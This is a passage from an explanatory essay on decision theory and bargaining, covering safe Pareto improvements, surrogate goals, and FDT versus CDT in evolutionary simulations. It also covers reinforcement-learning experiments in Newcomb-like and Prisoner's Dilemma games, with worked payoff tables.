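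Suppose a threatener demands $10 and the target refuses 20% of the time. Carrying out the original threat would cost the threatener $30 and the target $100. Carrying out the substitute threat would cost the threatener $29 and would not harm the target, judged by her original aims.

| Threat | Threatener expects | Target expects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $30 = $2.00 | −0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $100 = −$28 |
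| Substitute | 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $29 = $2.20 | −0.8 × $10 = −$8 |

Both do better with the substitute, but he still collects $8 on average, so it reduces the damage from threats without reducing what they extract. The substitute must cost him slightly less to carry out than the original threat, or he has no reason to switch. If it cost him much less, he would have a reason to make more threats, because a threat that cost him nothing to carry out would be worth $8 to him instead of $2.

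A substitute could also help a target who never pays. In mechanical blackmail, an FDT agent who refuses loses $1,000,000 whenever the blackmailer threatens her by mistake. A harmless substitute that cost the blackmailer just as much would spare her this loss without making blackmail more attractive.

### Two countries and a desert

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it or refrain. By default the countries send armies, and if both demand the desert, there is a war. The countries can agree to send unarmed leaders instead, and instruct their representatives to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

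| Representatives' choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs representatives act on under the agreement | Countries' real payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First refrains, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choice as before with different labels, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will choose the same way. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise the outcome is the same.

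The countries don't need to know how likely war was. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would have broken out one time in sixteen. In that case, the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. A country that was sure of winning still gets 2, whereas a driver who is sure that the other will swerve would lose by agreeing to toss a coin.

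Each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. An unarmed country that faced an army would get −5.

### Why a party might stay out

The agreement is safe only if it doesn't change how the countries bargain. Both know that a clash is now harmless, so by their real payoffs, each does better by demanding the desert whatever the other does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if the other refrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the other demands. Each therefore has a reason to appoint a more aggressive representative.

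Suppose the first country intends to demand the desert and thinks there is a 10% chance that the second will too. Without the agreement, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. With the agreement, its expected payoff is 1.9 if the second country behaves as before, but only 1 if the second country always demands the desert. The first country gains by joining only if the second country's chance of demanding the desert stays below 50%.

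Because of this worry, DiGiovanni's Clippy refuses to use descending lists of offers. DiGiovanni regards safe Pareto improvements as the closest thing to a technical solution to bargaining problems, but doesn't think they are certain to work.

The second country could promise that the agreement won't lead it to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two ways to make such a promise precise. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side joins. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't join.

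An agent can meet the first standard and fail the second. It might demand 60% of a resource from everyone, but only because it expects most of them to join an agreement that makes clashes harmless. If it had known they wouldn't join, it would have demanded 50%. Anyone who stays out therefore faces a more aggressive opponent than they would have without the agreement. Researchers haven't settled whether an agreement needs to meet the stricter standard.

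### When joining pays

DiGiovanni and colleagues study players who submit programs at the same time and may have mistaken beliefs about each other. They add a renegotiation step to each player's original program, which they call its default:

1. The program checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, the program follows its default.
2. If both renegotiate, they work out what their defaults would do against each other.
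3. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

In the scheduling example, two assistants that each insist on their own slot could use this step to settle on slot 3, so that each person gets a value of 1 instead of nothing.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to do worse by adding this step, provided the player is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the other program doesn't renegotiate or proposes something different, the player gets what it would have got anyway. If the two proposals match, neither player does worse than under the defaults.

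The players may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. Each person wants the assistants to choose that person's favourite slot, so the original dispute can start again. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the other program. They define each player's floor as the lowest payoff that player gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. A program can safely accept improvements that raise the other player's payoff no higher than that player's floor. The other player gains nothing by bargaining harder for such an offer, because it gives them no more than they would get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. Under somewhat stronger assumptions about what players believe, programs that extend their offers in this way guarantee both players at least their floors.

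How much this helps depends on the game. In Chicken, the floor is −1, the payoff for giving way, so two drivers who would have crashed each lose at most 1 instead of 100. But if two AIs are fighting over a resource worth 100, the floor is 0, because the efficient outcomes include those in which one side gets everything. A guarantee of 0 doesn't help them if a fight would leave each side with 25 on average. The floor protects players only from outcomes worse than complete surrender, and many destructive fights are not that bad. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players may fail to agree on anything better than the floor.

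The Center on Long-Term Risk has identified several weaknesses in these results. The programs offer the floor even to opponents who have begun to bargain more aggressively, which invites exploitation. The Center thinks it can fix this by attaching a condition to the offer, but hasn't confirmed that the mathematics works. Agents might also respond to crude facts about each other, such as whether someone joins these agreements at all, and demand more from anyone who does. The proofs also assume that everyone commits at the same time, although unpublished work suggests that the main argument may hold without this assumption.

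The programs also need to check exactly what another program would have done in different circumstances. This is easy for short programs that can read each other, but much harder for countries or AI systems that make many decisions before they bargain. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify only afterwards. The Center hopes a surrogate goal might be easier to check, because an outsider would only need to confirm that an AI had adopted the goal and had full control over the bargaining.

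Oesterheld has pointed out another gap in the case for these agreements. An agreement can be better than the default however the representatives would have played, and still be worse for one party than giving its representative some other instruction. For example, a country that expects its rival to back down might order its representative to demand the desert with an army, and get a payoff of 2. Showing that the agreement improves on leaving the decision to the representatives isn't enough to persuade that country to join.

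The effect of a surrogate goal may also depend on when an agent adopts it. An agent that adopts the goal before choosing its demands will still care about the substitute threat when it chooses them. It has less reason to be moderate if it chooses its demands first, knowing that the substitute will do it no real harm. Agents in a commitment race may lock in their demands before they have considered any such agreement.

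### Payments and outside bettors

The two countries rely on representatives who will treat a harmless clash as a war. Players who act for themselves can't simply decide to do that, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for agreements that keep the players' real incentives intact. The players first commit to actions and payments for every combination of words such as "dare" and "swerve", and then each writes down one word. The resulting payoffs must have the same structure as in the original game, so that the players have no reason to choose differently than they would have there.

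In one version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. The first driver gets 6 if only the second swerves, and the second gets 5 if only the first swerves. A driver who swerves alone gets 1. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find an agreement with payments that changes the first driver's four possible payoffs from −9, 1, 3 and 6 to −6, 2, 3.6 and 6, and leaves the second driver's unchanged. Neither driver does worse, but the agreement removes only a third of the first driver's loss from a crash and none of the second driver's.

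If each driver would get 5 for daring alone, even this is impossible. The payoffs then total 6 in every outcome except a crash, so the drivers can't raise one driver's payoff in those outcomes without lowering the other's. Making only the crash less harmful would change their incentives. The version of Chicken with payoffs of 5, −1, 0 and −100 has a similar problem, and by Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorem, payments between the drivers can't produce a safe Pareto improvement there either.

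The drivers can still benefit by involving someone else. In the symmetric game, they agree that if both write "dare", they will choose actions worth 6 in total and pay 24 to an outsider. This leaves them with −18 between them, the same as if they had crashed, so they have the same reason to avoid writing "dare". But the outsider receives the 24 that a real crash would have destroyed, and will pay the drivers in advance for the right to it.

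If each driver writes "dare" one time in six, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, both do so one time in 36. The right to the payment is then worth 24 ÷ 36, or two thirds of a point. Selling it at that price raises the drivers' expected total from 5⅓ to 6, the most they could get in this game. The buyer must have no influence over how they play, and the drivers must not commit to writing "dare" more often to raise the price.

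Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the other methods on 50,000 randomly generated two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common and more valuable. It also tended to make the selection problem harder, because players who can pay each other can bargain over who receives the gains.

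## Do agents that follow these theories do better, singly or as a group?

Agreements can limit the damage from threats whichever decision theory the parties follow, so we can't learn from them whether agents do better by following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares measure winning by average payoff, so people can test it by letting agents play each other and adding up the results. A way of deciding can raise an agent's own payoff while lowering the average payoff of the whole population.

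### FDT in an evolving population

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses a computer simulation in which FDT agents compete with others. The main game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player scores 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 10 and the cooperator scores 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of cooperators, defectors and FDT agents. Topper counts the defectors as CDT agents, since a CDT agent defects against anyone in a single game.

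Before each game, both players get a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. After 100 rounds, the program copies 1% of the agents and removes 1%. High earners are more likely to be copied, and low earners are more likely to be removed. The program also switches 0.1% of the agents to a random type.

At first, the FDT agents cooperate only when the signal identifies the other player as FDT. These are the average payoffs in the first generation:

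| Player | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| Defector (CDT) | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

FDT agents did slightly worse than defectors against the other two types but more than made up for it against each other, and they came to dominate the population. This was good for the group too, since a population of only FDT agents would average 6.7 under the same rule, compared with 4 for a population of defectors.

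The result depends on how well the agents can read each other. When signal accuracy was 60% or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents, but an accuracy of about 65% was enough for them to take over.

Topper also started some runs with a large CDT majority. FDT still won eventually, and Topper concludes that CDT is vulnerable to invasion. But without random switching, CDT agents continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one. Topper reports that FDT agents began cooperating with each other only when the two groups were about equal. Until then they played exactly like defectors, so their numbers must have grown because of random switching rather than higher payoffs.

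The second game is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. With rewards of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average 9,910 and two-boxers 1,100. FDT spread quickly even when all agents started out following CDT, which is unsurprising because the predictor rewards predictable one-boxers so well.

In the third game, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two thirds of the average guess. FDT agents guessed 21.05 in the first round, which was exactly right, while CDT agents guessed 23.68. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper's CDT agents ignored one another when they estimated the average, which Topper admits is a rather shallow model. An agent can follow CDT and still predict what others like it will guess.

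The signal in the Prisoner's Dilemma was equally accurate for every type of agent, but *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* points out that real predictors will probably be more accurate for some types than others. More importantly, agents couldn't threaten each other in any of the three games. The study is good evidence that FDT agents can benefit from recognising and cooperating with each other, but it doesn't test the critics' claim about threats.

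### Hawks and doves

Biologists use the Hawk-Dove game, a relative of Chicken, to model contests between animals. Two animals want a prize worth 4. Two doves get 2 each. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, who gets nothing. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury worth −10, so each averages ½ × 4 − ½ × 10 = −3.

If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 4(1 − h) − 3h, or 4 − 7h, and a dove averages 2 − 2h. The whole population averages 2 − 5h².

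| Share of hawks | A hawk averages | A dove averages | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The first hawk does twice as well as the doves around it, so hawks multiply until they make up 40% of the population. Hawks and doves then both average 1.2, but they would all have had 2 if everyone had stayed a dove. A policy can therefore spread because it benefits whoever has it, even though it leaves the group worse off.

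Hawks and doves inherit their behaviour and don't reason about it. To see what FDT might do here, suppose FDT and CDT agents can recognise each other, and CDT agents give way to anyone they expect to fight. Two FDT agents know they will act alike, so they share the prize and get 2 each. An FDT agent facing a CDT agent commits to fighting and gets 4. Two CDT agents play the game's mixed equilibrium, each choosing hawk 40% of the time, and average 1.2 each.

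In a population that is half FDT and half CDT agents, the FDT agents average 3 and the CDT agents 0.6. As FDT spreads, the average payoff of the remaining CDT agents falls towards 0. Once everyone follows FDT, the average is 2, up from 1.2 when everyone followed CDT, so in this case the bullies' theory is better for the population in the end.

FDT agents reach this good outcome only if they treat each other as copies. Suppose instead that they form two equally large groups, which reason differently enough that each expects the other to give way. Agents share with members of their own group and fight members of the other. Each agent averages ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5, far below what CDT agents get.

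### Can CDT agents get the same benefits?

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni doubts that selection would favour theories like FDT even where CDT agents seem to lose. A CDT agent that expects to face predictors can bind itself in advance to take one box. The commitment causes the later prediction, so CDT itself recommends it. Topper's CDT agents had no chance to do this. If they had, they could also have averaged 9,910, minus whatever they gave up to bind themselves. Topper stresses this loss because an FDT agent avoids it, which gives FDT an advantage, but the advantage is small if the loss is small.

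DiGiovanni thinks selection favours agents whose character leads others to treat them well, but not agents who act as if they had influenced others when they had no opportunity to do so. One example is paying in a counterfactual mugging that the agent had no chance to prepare for. This example isn't convincing if Omega makes the offer to many agents, because those who would pay get $499,500 on average and would multiply. The other example, making a fair demand that opponents won't see until they have set their own, is stronger because the agent gains nothing by being fair.

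A commenter replied that a CDT agent that commits to acting like an FDT agent has in effect conceded the argument. The commenter also thought DiGiovanni was inconsistent, because agents who made such commitments would no longer have the bargaining problems DiGiovanni worries about. DiGiovanni answered that the useful commitments cover only cases where other agents can see them and respond, and that they don't make two bargainers' decisions depend on each other. This seems right, and the example of the two groups of FDT agents who fight shows that following the same theory doesn't guarantee this dependence either.

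People also disagree about how often the theories would lead to different behaviour. Topper argues that our faces give away our intentions, so everyday life is full of problems like Newcomb's, and that FDT gives us a reason to vote. DiGiovanni replies that most of these cases involve ordinary causes. If someone seriously considers betraying a friend, the thought may cause the expression that gives her away. Resolving to be bold in a job interview makes a candidate seem more confident. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that CDT gives the right answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in large elections. Programs are easier to copy and inspect than people, so they are better subjects for testing whether the theories lead to different behaviour.

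### What learning programs choose

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which choices bring rewards. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied programs that estimate the value of each action, usually take the one that looks best and occasionally try the others. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5, and the probability that the opaque box holds 10 equals the probability that the program takes only the opaque box.

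One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. Two-boxing earns 5 more whatever the program's current policy, so the program learns to do it more often. But as p falls, the predictor fills the box less often, and the program ends up with 5 instead of the 10 it could have had. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program keeps exploring and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no other action would do better for someone following it. The only ratifiable policy here is to take both boxes. In some other problems, the program never settles on a policy.

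The result depends on a predictor that forecasts the program's general policy but not its random experiments. If the predictor forecasts each actual choice, even an ordinary learner will learn that one-boxing pays more. This might be why *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found that basic learners settled on the choice with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

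Bell and colleagues also describe a driverless car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so the car learns that careful driving works better. It then always drives carefully, like the driver in Chicken who always swerves, and once people know this, they cut it off.

A program that assigns values to whole policies, rather than single actions, can avoid this trap. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built one and tested it on a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the first box and up to $10 in the second. It took only the second box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, as it should. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

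*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised learners that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such a learner cooperates with a copy of itself because it treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. This is EDT's reasoning rather than FDT's. Oesterheld (2019) argues that if an overseer scores an agent's choices by their expected utility, the agent's behaviour can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as on the agent's. What a program learns in these problems therefore depends heavily on how people design and reward it.

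*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. One of its measures is how often two models agree on questions about problems like Newcomb's, where random answers would match about 34% of the time.

The experiment closest to the critics' argument is by Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained programs on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and the programs learned to cooperate. Each program played half its games against another learner and half against a simple fixed strategy, and had to infer which it was facing.

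To find out why, the researchers took a program that had learned to adapt to its opponents, stopped it from learning between games, and trained a new program against it. The new program learned to extort the adaptable one, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms and taking the larger share of the rewards. When two extorters then trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more. Programs that trained only against other learners ended up defecting against each other.

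So learners do come to exploit opponents who adapt to them, as the critics would expect, but in this game two exploiters made each other better off. The same may not happen in Chicken. A player whose attempt at extortion fails in a long Prisoner's Dilemma loses a few points and has time to try something else, whereas two drivers who both refuse to swerve crash at once.

### Can any agent win everywhere?

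*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* argues that no way of deciding does best against every opponent. ("LDT" stands for logical decision theory, a collective name for theories like FDT.) Two players each name a whole number of dollars, with a minimum of $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, both get what they named, and otherwise they get nothing. One possible player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. Now take any agent, X:

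- If X always names $1 against the rock, consider a game against X. A copy of X gets at most $5 on average, because the two are in the same position and share at most $10. The rock gets $9.
- If X sometimes names more than $1 against the rock, consider a game against the rock. X averages less than $1, while a player who always names $1 gets $1.

Either way, there is an opponent against whom something else does better than X.

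Defenders of FDT reply that the first game isn't a fair problem, since X treats natural rocks and planted ones differently. One commenter said that calling the rock rational is like calling it more rational to buy a particular lottery ticket because that ticket wins.

The second game is harder to call unfair, since every agent faces the same rock. An FDT agent can do as well as anyone by naming $1, but if it suspects that someone planted the rock, it may refuse and lose the dollar.

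The argument rules out a theory that wins against everyone, but one theory might still do best against the opponents it is likely to meet. Suppose that some players always demand $9, and that the rest adapt by taking $1 from them and $5 from each other. If a share s of the players are demanders, a demander averages 9(1 − s) and an adapter averages 5(1 − s) + s. Demanders spread until s reaches 80%, where the two averages are equal and everyone averages $1.80 instead of $5.

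If some players demand $9 and leave $1, and the others follow Yudkowsky's rule by accepting the $1 slightly less than five times in nine, the demanders earn less than the others and die out. But while any demanders remain, a player who always takes the $1 earns more than one who follows the rule, and if enough players always take it, demanding $9 becomes profitable again.
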